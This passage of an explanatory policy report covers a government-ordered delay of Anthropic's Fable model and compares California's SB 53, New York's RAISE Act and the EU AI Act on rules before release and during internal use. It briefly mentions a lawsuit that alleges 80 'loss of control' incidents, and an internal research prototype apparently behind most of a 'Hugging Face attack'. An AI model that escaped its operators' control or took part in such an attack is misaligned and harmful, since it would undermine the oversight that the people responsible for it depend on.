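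Without rules, favouritism is also hard to exclude. The government forced Anthropic to act but only asked OpenAI. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and The Decoder says this dispute was probably a factor. A more innocent explanation is that Fable was already on sale when officials acted, while GPT-5.6 was not. Published criteria would make it much easier to tell which explanation is right.

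Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, argued that the order against Anthropic would help China. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no dangers that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. If he is right, the order kept very little from attackers while pushing foreign customers towards Anthropic's competitors.

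The delay probably had little effect on the AI race. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep developing new models while they waited, and the best open-weight models were still months behind in cyber abilities. A company would rarely lose its lead over a delay of a few weeks. Repeated or open-ended delays would do more damage, because customers would learn that they couldn't depend on American models.

Defenders also had to wait for Sol. OpenAI said it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, yet only about 20 customers could use it at first. Fable's users, by contrast, lost a tool they had already started to use. A two-week wait for a new model does little harm, but suddenly losing a model may seriously disrupt a security team that has built its work around it.

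The government could answer many of these objections and keep most of the benefit of a review by publishing which test results would trigger a delay, sticking to the 30-day limit, giving the company written reasons and letting it appeal. Officials would still need some discretion, since nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have laws on the most capable models, but none of these laws requires a company to get official approval before it releases a new general-purpose model.

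| Law | Before release | While a model is used internally | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on the model no later than its release | Assess and manage catastrophic risks | The public gets the framework and model report; the state gets summaries of internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mostly the same as California | Mostly the same as California | The public and a state office |
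| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; companies that sign the code also report on the model | Disputed | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must follow the frameworks they publish, and they can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Their model reports must summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. But a company can publish the report on the day of release, as OpenAI did with the system card for GPT-6.2, so the public has no chance to object beforehand.

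The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours.

These laws give companies' promises some legal force, but perhaps less than it seems. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, so it might be able to break one of those extra promises without breaking SB 53. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

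California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents about its decisions, which publishing a system card doesn't require.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

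The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the largest risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Those that sign it give the AI Office a report on each model, normally before they put it on the European market. OpenAI has also committed to reconsider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

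It is much less clear what happens if a company never offers the model to anyone else. Pistillo (2026) treats this as an open question in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and sets out the arguments on both sides.

The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, and its definition of that phrase includes a company's own use. It can also apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. An American company might therefore come under the Act if its staff in the EU used an internal system, or if the system's output reached customers there.

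However, the Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The duties on large-scale risks fall under the rules for models, and mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act says that a company's purely internal use of its own model generally doesn't count as putting it on the market, as long as that use isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. The passage also says that models with "systemic risk", the most powerful group, should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it can be cited both for and against applying those duties to internal use.

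Two exemptions make the question harder, one of which covers AI that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. A model that also screens job applicants or writes code for customers wouldn't qualify. But lawyers could reasonably disagree about a model used only to help build the next commercial product, since that is research with a business purpose.

The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or on the market. If a company's own use counts as putting a system into service, this exemption ends when staff start to rely on the system for their work. That date can be hard to identify because the line between testing and deployment is blurry.

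Pistillo argues that the rules and exemptions can be consistent if each is read in its most plausible sense. The code of practice also gives some support for covering internal use, because it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and companies would mostly use that ability themselves. But even a broad reading might leave some dangerous models uncovered. One of the exemptions would probably have applied to Internal Model 1, the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
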